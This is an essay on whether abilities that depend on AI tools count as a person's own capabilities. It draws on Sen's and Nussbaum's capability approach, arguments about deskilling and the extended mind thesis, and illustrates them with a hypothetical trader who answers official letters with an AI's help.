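# Whether capabilities that depend on AI assistance belong to the person

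## Internal and combined capabilities, and the abilities an AI tool adds

Many people can now do certain things only while an artificial intelligence (AI) tool is available. Someone who reads little of a country's official language can photograph a letter from the tax office, ask a chatbot what it means and send back a correct reply, but can't do this when the chatbot is down. Whether such an ability belongs to the person is a question for political philosophy and for the measurement of well-being. It also matters to anyone who builds an AI to expand what people can do, because the builder has to decide how to count the part that the AI supplies.

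Most of the vocabulary for the question comes from the capability approach, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on it. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, voting or answering a letter. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses to, which requires more than permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. She lacks the capability to vote, as does a woman who lives near a polling station in a country where women may not use it.

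The definition of a capability includes choice. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) explains this with Sen's example of a person who is fasting and a person who is starving. Both have the same nutritional functioning, but only the person fasting could eat. Similarly, someone who can answer a letter but leaves it in a drawer still has the capability to answer it.

### Why opportunities, and not goods or satisfaction

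Sen argued for this measure by elimination. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979), a lecture given at Stanford, considers how other theories would treat a man with a disability that limits how far he can move about. Utilitarians want the largest possible sum of satisfaction, so they give him extra income only if he gets more satisfaction from it than other people would, and he may well get less. Someone who wants everybody to be equally satisfied will help him as long as he is unhappy. But he loses that claim if a cheerful temperament, low expectations or faith in a reward after death makes him as satisfied as anyone else. The philosopher John Rawls had proposed comparing people by "primary goods" such as rights, income and the social bases of self-respect. The disabled man has as many of these as his neighbours, so that measure gives him no claim either.

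Sen concluded that if a disabled person has a claim to extra resources that neither utility nor Rawls's primary goods can account for, it must rest on his being unable to do a basic thing that others can. Sen saw an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's framework because it identified advantage with goods, when advantage is a relation between goods and the people who use them. The same goods do more for some people than for others. *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (Carnegie Council, 2000) gives the example of money to build a shelter, which does little for a woman who is too ill to build or whose male relatives can take the money from her. By the same reasoning, neither the number of AI subscriptions in a town nor users' ratings of the product would be enough to determine how much the tools have done for the people there.

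In the lecture *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used a bicycle to illustrate a sequence of four steps. The bicycle is a commodity, and it has a characteristic, transportation. That characteristic gives its owner the capability to move about in a way that he could not without the bicycle. The capability may in turn give him pleasure. Sen placed the standard of living at the third step, capability. In this example, an ability that a person has only while he has the tool counts as that person's capability, which bears on abilities that depend on AI.

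But a bicycle is useless to someone who cannot ride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "conversion factor" for anything that determines how much functioning a person gets from a resource. It sorts these factors into personal (fitness, having learned to ride), social (whether custom allows women to cycle) and environmental (roads), and lists reading skill as a personal factor. An AI that reads a letter for its user is therefore an unusual resource. It is external, like the bicycle, but it also does part of the work that, in the capability approach, normally depends on the person's own skill.

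### Basic, internal and combined capability

Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which are those abilities together with the external conditions needed to use them. She illustrates the distinction with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who left an abusive husband and began supporting herself with the help of a loan.

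*Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later training possible, such as a newborn's potential for language. (Sen has used the phrase differently, for the ability to reach the minimum that keeps a person out of poverty.) *Internal capabilities* are developed states of the person. Nussbaum includes personality traits, intellectual and emotional capacities, bodily fitness, learning, and skills of perception and movement. Vasanti's are her sewing skill, the political skill she learned, her new self-confidence and her freedom from an earlier fear. She developed these, mostly in dealings with other people.

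*Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with the social, political and economic conditions in which a person can actually choose the functioning. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum described them as "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". Many societies educate people well enough to speak on political matters and then punish them for speaking. These people have the internal capability but not the combined one. The same is true of immigrants who understand politics but have no legal right to take part. Conversely, a person may live where anyone is free to criticise the government but never have learned to think critically or speak in public. Nussbaum wants two terms because a decent society has two jobs, developing people's powers and keeping open the opportunities to use them, and a government can do one while neglecting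 the other.

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2014), in *Unpacking functionings and capabilities, part 1*, condenses the definition into a formula: combined capabilities equal internal capabilities plus external circumstances. The plus sign can mislead readers into thinking that more of one term will make up for less of the other. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, uses the logical "and" instead. If C is the ability inside the person and O is the opportunity outside, a person has the full freedom only when both hold, C ∧ O. A person can fall short by having ability without opportunity, opportunity without ability, or neither. A skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum who has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal to work with has C without O, while someone who has a yard full of good bricks but doesn't know how to lay them has O without C. Brune adds that both come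 in degrees, so a person can have a little of one and a lot of the other.

An AI tool is hard to place in this scheme. It seems to belong under O, with the bricks and the polling stations, because it is equipment that somebody else makes and runs. But when it reads and drafts for its user, it supplies comprehension and composition, which are on Nussbaum's list of internal capabilities.

Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, objects to Nussbaum's term "internal capability" on the grounds that, if a capability is a real opportunity, an internal capability is not one. A woman with healthy legs who may not leave the house without a male relative has one of the preconditions for going for a walk, but no opportunity to do so. Robeyns would rather speak of skills, talents, character traits and abilities, and keep "capability" for what Nussbaum calls combined capabilities. The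 choice of label makes little substantive difference, but calling a skill an internal *capability* suggests that it is already what an assessor of well-being wants to count, and whether it is remains part of the dispute over AI.

Nussbaum warns that her distinction between internal and combined capabilities is "not sharp", because people usually acquire an internal capability by some kind of functioning and may lose it when they have no opportunity to function. She keeps the distinction as a heuristic for diagnosing what a society does well and badly. Brune notes that some adults who cannot read and write well enough to manage never learned to, while others learned and then lost the skill through long lack of practice. A person's circumstances therefore help determine which internal capabilities she later has. A tool may build up a skill by giving its user practice, or let it fade by removing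 every occasion for practice.

### Rosa and her letters

In a hypothetical case, Rosa sells vegetables at a market in a country whose official language she speaks passably but reads badly. She may receive ten kinds of official letter, such as a trading licence renewal, a tax demand or a notice about her rent. To deal with a letter, she has to understand what it requires and send an adequate reply in time. She can deal with two of the ten kinds on her own and nine with an AI on her phone.

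The next year could go two ways. In the teaching version, the AI explains each letter and lets Rosa try an answer before correcting it, and by the end of the year she can deal with six kinds of letter on her own. In the doing-it-for-her version, the AI reads the letters and writes the replies, Rosa presses "send", and after a year she can deal with only one kind on her own. In both versions she can still deal with nine kinds with the AI.

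| Kinds of letter Rosa can deal with, out of ten | Without the AI | With the AI | Only with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| After a year, teaching version | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| After a year, doing-it-for-her version | 1 | 9 | 8 |

Rosa's *aided capability* is what she can do while the AI is available, and her *unaided capability* is what she can do when the AI is absent and everything else stays the same. On an ordinary working day nobody could tell the two Rosas apart, because both get nine kinds of letter answered. Nussbaum remarks that in practice it is hard to do anything but infer a capability from observed functioning, and here the observed functioning is aided. To find out Rosa's unaided capability, somebody has to give her a letter to answer without the AI.

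Rosa's internal capability consists of what she herself brings: her vocabulary, her knowledge of how the licensing office works, and her confidence in dealing with officials. Her unaided capability, which is what she can do without the AI, also depends on her circumstances. The post has to arrive, and the office has to accept replies from people like her. If a neighbour has always helped her with the tax forms, that help still counts, because only the AI has been removed. If the licensing office stopped taking paper and moved to a website that Rosa could not access, her unaided capability would fall although she had forgotten nothing.

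A test without the AI can also miss some of Rosa's skills, such as knowing what to ask the AI and noticing that its draft states her income wrongly. Both are internal capabilities in Nussbaum's sense, developed by practice. A low score on such a test therefore does not prove that Rosa has learned nothing.

Counting letters is crude, because the table gives an eviction notice the same weight as a change in the market's opening hours. Sen admitted that combining different capabilities into one index was a serious problem for his proposal, and Nussbaum holds that putting them on a single numerical scale distorts them. But Rosa's letters all concern one narrow capability, so the count is good enough for an illustration.

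### What "belong" can mean

Someone who asks whether the seven extra letters at the start belong to Rosa may be asking whether the ability is part of her the way her memory is, whether she deserves credit for it, or whether it should count in assessing how well off she is.

Whether an ability is part of a person, whether she deserves credit for it, and whether it counts towards her standard of living are separate questions. Good eyesight is part of a person but earns her no credit. In Sen's bicycle example, the owner may have received the bicycle as a present, and it is not part of his body, yet the mobility it gives him counts towards his standard of living. An examiner testing Rosa's command of the official language would be right to refuse her a mark for a letter that the AI wrote. But the city could not tell from that mark whether she is about to lose her licence over an unanswered form.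 Nussbaum deliberately leaves desert out of the assessment. In her theory, people do not earn better treatment by being more skilled, and those who need more help to reach an adequate level get more.

She also uses the word "belong", which is easy to misapply here. Capabilities, she writes, "belong first and foremost to individual persons", and only derivatively to groups. She is objecting to the habit of treating a family or a nation as a single unit. If Rosa's son reads all the post, the household may run smoothly, but an assessor still has to find out what Rosa is able to do and be. The principle rules out assessing the household in Rosa's place, but it doesn't settle whether Rosa's own opportunities may depend on her son or a phone.

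The main question here is what should count when somebody assesses how well off Rosa is. Whether the AI is part of her matters, because if it is, even an assessor who counts only a person's own powers would count it. Credit matters much less. The purpose of the assessment also matters, and Robeyns insists that anyone who applies the capability approach should state it. A literacy teacher who wants to know whether Rosa has learned to read will look at the unaided column. A housing officer who wants to know whether she will miss a deadline next week has good reason to look at the aided one.

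Philosophers have given grounds for four answers. The first is that only the person's own developed abilities count, so Rosa starts with whatever abilities lie behind her two letters. Nussbaum's claim that there can be no combined capability without an internal one supports this view. The second is that an AI becomes part of someone's mind if she has integrated it closely enough into her thinking. This applies the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can, under certain conditions, be parts of a person's mind. The third is that a real opportunity counts whoever or whatever supplies it, which gives Rosa nine from the start. The fourth is that the nine count only if Rosa controls the supply, so that no company, official or relative can cut her off at will.

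## The view that only developed abilities of the person count

Nussbaum defines combined capabilities as including internal ones, so a society cannot produce combined capabilities without producing internal ones. She gives the example of some Indian states that let anyone take part in politics but fail to provide the basic health care and education that poor people need to do so. In her terms, the poor there have neither internal nor combined capabilities, although the state has done some things right. A city that gave every resident a free AI subscription but closed its adult literacy classes would be in a similar position.

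Suppose that Rosa, the market trader, receives a tax demand but doesn't know the official language well enough to understand it or write a reply. The AI does both for her. But if the AI counts as one of her external conditions, she still lacks the internal part of the combined capability, and better external conditions can't make up for that. On this reading, Rosa has no capability to answer tax demands, even if the AI answers them for her.

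That is an odd result, because the tax office gets its replies and Rosa chooses whether to send them. For Nussbaum, a functioning is the active realization of one or more capabilities, so if Rosa lacks the capability, answering the letter can't be one of her functionings. A supporter of the view has to say instead that Rosa *has her letters answered*, much as a hospital patient has her meals brought, which is good for her but isn't her own doing. Nussbaum similarly writes that people who are well nourished but have no power to reason and plan about their own nutrition are being looked after "the way we take care of infants".

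But a definition can't settle whether only developed abilities count. Robeyns (2016) argues in *Capabilitarianism* that three of the five features Nussbaum calls essential to the capability approach are not, and Nussbaum's definition of combined capability is likewise one theorist's choice. Defenders of the view need reasons for caring about developed abilities that would persuade someone who uses the words differently.

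### What a developed ability is good for

A developed ability goes wherever the person goes. If Rosa can read the letters herself, she can also read when her phone's battery is flat or when an official hands her a form at the counter. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, uses the example of an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronic equipment. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because if Rosa moved to a country with another official language, her reading skill would be of little use, while an AI that handles many languages would still work. Skills also fade without practice, and illness can destroy them. For some people the phone will be more reliable, and an argument from reliability would then favour the phone.

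Some abilities also support others. Nussbaum takes the idea of a "fertile" functioning, one that tends to promote other capabilities, from the political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, and she gives education as an example. If Rosa learns to read tax demands, she picks up words that help her with a tenancy agreement or a note from her son's school. The AI could read those to her too, but it can't easily replace the reading she does without deciding to, such as noticing a poster about new rules for market stalls that she would never have thought to photograph.

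Literacy also appears by name on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, as part of being able to think and reason in a way cultivated by an adequate education. She holds that a large amount of one central capability can't make up for the lack of another. So on her theory, Rosa's government would still owe her the chance to learn to read even if the AI solved all her problems with officials.

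A person who has a skill can also judge the help she gets. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, draws on Bainbridge's 1983 observation about automation that people can recall what they know quickly only if they use it often. If a machine handles the routine cases, a person is out of practice when an exception arrives. After a year of pressing "send", Rosa would have little skill of her own to rely on if the AI mishandled an eviction notice. Scientific American reports early evidence of such skill loss among professionals in medicine and computer science.

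### Deskilling and the good life

These reasons all treat skill as useful for something else. A more demanding reason is that developing one's abilities is itself part of living well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) gave an early version of this argument in *The Future of Military Virtue*, where she discussed *deskilling*, the loss of skills that follows when machines take over the work. Workers whose skills lose their value may lose income and independence, but Vallor argues that some skills are also worth having for their own sake. She thinks it would be regrettable if people could no longer make beautiful and useful objects, even if machines could make all the ones people want.

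Vallor considers moral skills far more valuable than craft skills, and she is concerned that soldiers could lose them. She follows Aristotle's account of virtue, in which people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first with guidance from an honest person, until they know whom to tell, when and how. Virtue requires this skill, but it also requires acting well reliably and for the right reasons. Autonomous weapons could deprive soldiers of practice in deciding when force is justified, and Vallor believes that the risk remains even if a human supervises the machine. She also points out that computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, so whether a given technology deskills people is an empirical question that her argument does not settle.

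Ferdman extends the concern to anyone who uses AI in daily life. She starts from *developmental perfectionism*, the view that people live well by developing and exercising core human capacities. These include the capacities to know and reason, form moral and social relationships, create, and exert one's will. On this view, the value of being on the summit of Everest comes from the climb, so someone who arrives by helicopter misses that value.

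Ferdman holds that to develop a capacity, a person has to gain control over it, which means starting the activity herself and adjusting it as she goes. She gains this control slowly, through practice and mistakes, and by learning from other people who show her how to do the activity and why it is worth doing. An AI that does the activity for her takes away the practice and often the contact with those people. Ferdman's main example is the AI assistant that organises its user's life. Someone who asks it how to find a career, and then does what it suggests, follows a plan she did not form. Ferdman holds that this is worse for the person's development even if the plan is good and fits her values.

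She calls the problem structural because she thinks it unrealistic to rely on individual willpower. Only "virtuous superheroes" would keep choosing the effortful way when an easier one is always available. The cumulative effect worries her most. Someone who hands over one task can still practise on many others, but may have few left if AI takes over writing, planning, searching and navigation together. If enough people stop practising a capacity, others also have fewer teachers and less reason to think it valuable.

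Ferdman accepts some automation. A washing machine frees people from drudgery, and handing over some planning does no harm if the person still uses her capacities elsewhere. She would accept AI assistants as interim tools that train their users to manage without them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction, arguing that whether handing over part of a task weakens or supports a capacity depends on whether the person still does the producing, attempting and revising. The teaching version of Rosa's AI meets this condition because she tries an answer before the AI corrects it, but the version that does the task for her does not.

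Even so, the argument gives only limited support to the claim that Rosa's seven extra letters shouldn't count. Ferdman separates core capacities from ordinary skills such as basket-weaving and coding, whose loss may be harmless. Reading tax forms looks more like coding than like the capacity to reason. Her argument is a reason to worry about Rosa's thinking if the AI takes over the letters and much else, but someone could share that worry and still count the letters.

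Ferdman's theory also values the *exercise* of capacities, and she wants environments to encourage it because people may not take the opportunities they have. Nussbaum wants governments to secure opportunities for adults and let them choose whether to take them, though she accepts compulsory education for children. If Rosa could attend a free reading class but preferred to watch television, Ferdman could regret the choice for Rosa's sake, while Nussbaum would see no ground for the government to press her. Robeyns argues, without relying on a theory of the good life, that a generous welfare state may require residents to learn to read, write and speak a language that gives them access to a job, as their side of a fair bargain. But this reason would be much weaker if an AI made Rosa equally able to work.

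### Glasses, writing and wheelchairs

Familiar aids are a problem for the view that only a person's own developed powers count. Many people can't read a letter without glasses. Others would miss their appointments if they didn't write them down, and a wheelchair user may have no way of getting to work without the chair. It would be absurd to say that these people lack the capabilities, and Sen argued for measuring capabilities partly because of what disabled people need in order to move about. Suspicion of aids is also very old. Ferdman opens with Socrates' warning, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, that writing would weaken people's memories.

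A defender of the view can reply that glasses only bring the page into focus, and the wearer still has to know how to read. Someone who never learned to read couldn't answer a letter by putting on glasses, but an AI would answer it whether or not the person could read. The defender can therefore count abilities that depend on aids for using one's own skill, but not those that depend on aids that do the skilled part.

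This works for glasses, but less well for writing, which takes over some of the remembering, and it fails for wheelchairs. Nussbaum includes bodily fitness and skills of movement among the internal capabilities, and for someone who can't walk, the chair replaces one of these. The defender will say that getting about is what matters, and that the user decides where to go and steers. But this redescribes the functioning, from *walking* to *getting about*, and Rosa can do the same. What matters to her is keeping her licence and paying the right tax, and she chooses this goal and directs the AI.

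The defender then needs a reason to describe the wheelchair user's functioning broadly and Rosa's narrowly. Nussbaum's list gives a partial reason. It includes being able to move freely from place to place without mentioning legs, but it does mention literacy. The AI has not made Rosa literate, so she still falls short on that item. The list gives no similar reason for refusing to count her dealings with the tax office, where reading is only a means. Nussbaum also allows that a surrogate may supply part of the internal capability of a person with a cognitive disability, so she can't hold that every part must always come from the person.

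### How much the person must contribute

Perhaps Rosa does have the internal capability she needs, because little is required of her. *Turning Capabilities into Functionings* (Austin, 2017) quotes an earlier definition in which Nussbaum calls internal capabilities states that are sufficient for functioning "so far as the person herself is concerned". Which states are sufficient depends on what the person's surroundings supply. In a town where officials explain every form aloud, people need less reading skill to pay their taxes. With an AI, Rosa needs to be able to know what she wants, ask for it and check the answer, which are also internal capabilities. If she has them, both parts of the definition are present and she has the combined capability after all.

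Nussbaum's remarks on Gujarat, Vasanti's home state, support the same conclusion. She infers from the high rate of political participation that the state has done well in extending political capabilities to everyone. She adds that it has done less well at promoting related internal capabilities, such as education and confidence, among women, the poor and religious minorities. It seems, then, that a woman with little schooling can have the capability to vote. This is in tension with the judgment that the poor in some Indian states have neither kind of capability. The two could be consistent if voting requires less of a person than other ways of taking part in politics.

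The defender can accept all this and ask what checking an AI involves. Suppose the tax office asks for Rosa's income, and the AI enters her yearly takings of 30,000 instead of the 12,000 left after paying her suppliers. If she has the figures read back to her, she will catch the mistake because she knows her own business, even if she doesn't read the official language well. But suppose she wants to dispute the bill and the AI drafts a request to pay it in instalments, which the office may take as an admission that she owes the money. To catch this, she would have to read the draft closely or know enough about tax procedure to ask the right question. She could ask the AI to translate its draft, but if it misunderstood her, the translation may hide the mistake, so a neighbour who reads well would be a better check.

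Rosa's contribution can range from pressing "send" on whatever appears to setting the aim, supplying the facts, questioning the draft and later explaining it to an official. Once the defender admits that directing and checking are internal capabilities, and the critic admits that pressing "send" is too little, they disagree only about how much of the work Rosa must do, not about whether a capability may depend on an AI.

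One answer is that it depends on what is at stake. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) says that people need not be experts in everything, but that human capacity becomes an urgent matter when the AI is involved in something consequential, others treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgment, and the people affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or ask for changes. Rosa's tax return meets all three conditions, while a birthday message in the official language meets none. A mistake on the return costs her money, the office treats the signed form as her own statement, and she may have to contest the bill.

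*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests another answer, which is that people who lose technical skills to machines may gain skill in judgment and virtue if they pay attention to how their own capacities are changing. For Rosa, that would mean reading less and becoming better at supervising the AI. The instalment letter shows a limit to this exchange, because some of the judgment she needs to supervise the AI depends on being able to read.

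### Tax letters and practical reason

How much must come from the person may also depend on whether she values the activity mainly for its result. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* accepts relying on a pocket calculator but objects to relying on a language model to choose whom to date. It argues that people should preserve the skills that make up individual and collective autonomy, such as making informed decisions about their lives and reaching decisions democratically. It also argues for preserving capacities that AI can't simulate, such as moral cognition. This second argument is less secure because it depends on the limits of the technology. Any reason for people to make their own moral decisions should still hold if AI becomes good at making them.

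Nussbaum's theory supports a similar distinction. She defines practical reason as being able to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the planning of one's life. Along with affiliation, the ability to live with and care about others, it organises and pervades all the other central capabilities. A tax letter is mainly meant to get the right sum to the office on time, so Rosa loses little if a machine writes it. In practical reason, the reasoning is itself the functioning. If an AI decided what Rosa should want from her life, she would not have planned anything, even if it chose well. Ferdman draws on a stronger claim by Heyd and Miller, that people partly become who they are by planning their lives, so nobody else could do it for them. She still allows the AI as a sounding board, so Rosa may ask it for suggestions, as she might ask a friend, provided that the decision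 remains hers.

An eviction notice can call for both kinds of ability. Rosa has to translate it and answer before a deadline, and the AI can do this for her without taking over anything central to her life. But she also has to decide whether to fight, negotiate or leave, and she will choose among the options as the AI describes them. Austin compares two school-leavers with equally good results. Deborah's family has always assumed that she will go to university, and she goes. Nobody close to Christine has ever been, the idea never comes up, and she takes a job in a call centre. Austin argues that university was objectively open to both but effectively open only to Deborah. An AI's summary could narrow Rosa's options in the same way. If it leaves out the tenant's right to appeal, she can still legally appeal, but she won't consider it unless she knows enough about tenancy, or asks enough questions,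 to discover the omission.

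## The view that a well-integrated AI becomes part of the person's mind

Someone who counts only a person's own abilities still has to decide where the person ends. The usual answer is the skin, which puts Rosa's vocabulary inside and her phone outside. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers rejected that answer in *The extended mind* (1998). They introduced the extended mind thesis, which holds that some of the tools people think with are parts of their minds.

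### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

The argument begins with a person who sees shapes on a screen and has to judge whether each would fit into a socket. She can turn the shape in her imagination, or press a button that turns it on the screen. In a futuristic version, she has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking. The button starts the same sort of computation, except that it happens outside her head. Treating that difference as decisive assumes that thinking can't happen outside the head, which is the point in dispute.

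Players of the computer game Tetris can choose between turning a shape in their heads and pressing a button to turn it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often turned a shape to find out whether it would fit, so pressing the button helped them decide where to put the shape as well as move it into position.

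Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to the *parity principle*, under which a thing's location does not affect whether it counts as part of a cognitive process. If some part of the world does a job that people would, without hesitation, regard as part of a cognitive process had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers then turn from thinking to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes to 53rd Street too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it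 before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

Clark and Chalmers reject the objection that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Every explanation of his behaviour would then have to mention the notebook, which they call "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so the two have different beliefs although they are the same inside.

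Clark and Chalmers did not think that everything a person consults becomes part of her mind. They listed four features of Otto's case that make the notebook a good candidate:

- *Constancy*: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- *Easy access*: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic endorsement*: he accepts what he reads there without question.
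- *Past endorsement*: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also thought the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

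### What would change for Rosa

If the thesis applies to Rosa, her AI is internal to her, so in Brune's notation it belongs to C, although it looked like part of O. Being able to understand a tax demand would then be one of Rosa's internal capabilities, and even an assessor who counted only a person's developed abilities would have to include it.

Rosa's table would still show two kinds of letter at the start without the AI and nine with it, but those numbers would mean something different. Testing her without the phone would be like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he doesn't know his way around the city. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of such a system lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of her brain would.

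The word "developed" fits a chatbot less easily than it fits Otto's notebook, however, because Otto built up the notebook himself, entry by entry, whereas a chatbot arrives ready-made. Rosa develops a way of working with the chatbot, learning how to photograph a letter, which facts to supply and what to ask next. The case for an internal capability has to rest on this practised combination of Rosa and the chatbot, so it is weaker on the day she installs the app than a year later.

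### Does Rosa's AI meet the conditions?

The condition of constancy is harder to apply to a phone than to a notebook. Smart (2017) points out in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* that Otto's notebook contains the information he needs, while a phone often only gives access to information stored elsewhere. Without a connection the phone may be almost useless, so the information has to be available, not just the device. Rosa therefore needs a charged battery, a signal, a working account and a company whose servers are running.

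Clark and Chalmers accept short interruptions. Otto doesn't take the notebook into the shower, and Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she falls asleep. The information only has to be available when the person needs it. Rosa has weeks to answer most of her letters, so an outage of one afternoon does no harm. At the licensing office, where an official wants a form signed immediately, the same outage would leave her unable to deal with the form, so she may meet the condition for her letters but not for these visits.

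Rosa can also deal with two kinds of letter by herself, but the AI may still be part of how she deals with them when she uses it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) considered a similar problem in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions using passages from a database of 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether the database extends the model, not whether a model extends its user, but some of their reasoning carries over. The model already contained a good deal of information about Clark's work. They concluded that an outside source can be part of the process even when the system could answer without it, provided that the system really uses what it retrieves. Similarly, Inga could look up an address in a notebook even if she also remembered it.

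They still denied that Digital Andy was an extended system, because an outside app started each search and the model only received the results. Otto, by contrast, opens the notebook himself. Rosa is like Otto when she decides to photograph a letter and ask about it. If an assistant watched her inbox and answered the tax office on standing instructions, she would be more like Digital Andy.

Rosa does better on easy access, since she takes a picture and asks a question in her own language. Clark and Chalmers allow for slow connections. Their character Lucy has an inefficient link to her own memory and still believes what she remembers. They become doubtful only where someone has to struggle and gets mixed results. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) acknowledges that this can happen with AI, describing how exasperating the search for the right prompt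 and context can be. A routine renewal would give Rosa no such trouble, but a long dispute with her landlord might.

Automatic endorsement is a more serious obstacle. In Clark's later wording, which Smart quotes, a person should accept information from the resource more or less automatically and not usually scrutinise it, "unlike the opinions of other people". But if Rosa's AI enters her yearly takings as her income, accepting the figure will cost her money. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. It concludes that a language model is "consulted, not extended" when its user handles it well.

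As it stands, the condition favours the wrong user. Rosa satisfies it if she presses "send" on whatever appears, but not if she has the figures read back to her. The AI would become part of her mind because she had stopped checking it. There would then be more reason to say that she gained an internal capability from the version that does the task for her than from the version that teaches her.

A defender can loosen the condition. People also check their own memories when a lot depends on them, and someone who goes back to make sure she turned off the stove is still relying on a memory of her own. Perhaps Rosa only has to trust the AI by default where it has proved reliable. She could accept the market's new opening hours from it as readily as she accepts her own memories, but question its letters to the tax office. The AI would then be part of her mind for some purposes and an adviser for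 others.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* instead drops the condition. It adopts José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders" for tools that expand what people can do without requiring them to accept every answer. On this approach, the tool's classification matters less than how it affects what the person can do unaided and what the person and the tool achieve together. An assessor would need both columns of Rosa's table to judge this.

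Clark also wants users to be careful. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), he argues that it is basic to human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that ensure the thinking people hand over supports the thinking they still do themselves. They should choose which mental work to give to an AI as carefully as they choose what to let into their own heads.

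This advice conflicts with automatic endorsement if it means examining every answer. The two fit together better if the person chooses tools and tasks carefully beforehand. Rosa might decide that the AI can handle market notices by itself, but that she must hear anything about money read aloud before it leaves the phone. She could then trust the AI with the notices without thinking about it each time.

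Most of the AI's output cannot meet the remaining condition, past endorsement. Otto accepted each entry when he wrote it, but Rosa has never seen the sentence that the AI is about to produce. However, Cuffari and colleagues note that memory systems can adapt a model to a particular user, so the AI may have her licence number and last year's takings because she supplied them. Those stored facts resemble Otto's entries, but the translation and the draft do not.

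This may matter less than it seems, because Clark and Chalmers make two claims that need different support. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that thinking can take place partly outside the brain from the more contentious claim that particular beliefs can be located there. Her example of the first is a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses. Like the AI's answers, the calculator's are new, and nobody endorses them in advance. The AI might therefore do part of Rosa's reading without containing any of her beliefs about her tax bill.

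The parity principle makes a better case for counting the AI's explanations as part of Rosa's mind than for counting its drafts. It applies only to processes that people would readily call part of her thinking if they happened inside her body. If an implant made the meaning of an official letter occur to Rosa in her own language as she looked at it, few people would hesitate to call this part of her reading. If an implant moved her hand to write a reply in sentences that she couldn't read, many people would hesitate to call that her thinking, even though everything happened inside her body.

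### Coupled to a mind or part of one

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that two processes can affect each other without becoming the same kind of process, so a thing can be causally coupled to a mind without being part of it. Rosa's reply reaches the tax office only if a postal van carries it, and the collection times affect when she writes, but the van does none of her thinking. Similarly, her dependence on the AI doesn't show that it is part of her mind. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) summarises the dispute.

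Clark replied that he and Chalmers had not confused being connected to a mind with being part of one. They never claimed that coupling makes a notebook think. A single neuron isn't cognitive by itself either, he argued, and both the neuron and the notebook count as parts of a mind because of the role they play in a larger system. This refutes the charge of confusion, but it leaves open which roles are cognitive.

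Adams and Aizawa's own answer is that cognitive processes must involve content that isn't derived from anything else. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because people use them that way, whereas thoughts supposedly have their meaning without anyone interpreting them. Clark allows that a mind can contain both kinds of content. A critic can also apply the parity principle in reverse, arguing that because turning a shape on a screen isn't thinking, doing the same job with an implant wouldn't be thinking either. The principle requires people to treat the two cases alike, but it doesn't determine which judgment they should give up.

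The philosopher Robert Rupert defends a more modest account called embedded cognition, which holds that people rely heavily on their tools to think but the thinking remains in the person. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* traces the disagreement to one claim, that some of what people ordinarily call the environment is literally part of the mind. Extended mind theorists accept this claim and embedded cognition theorists reject it. Both views can explain Otto's walk to the museum, so his behavior can't settle which is right.

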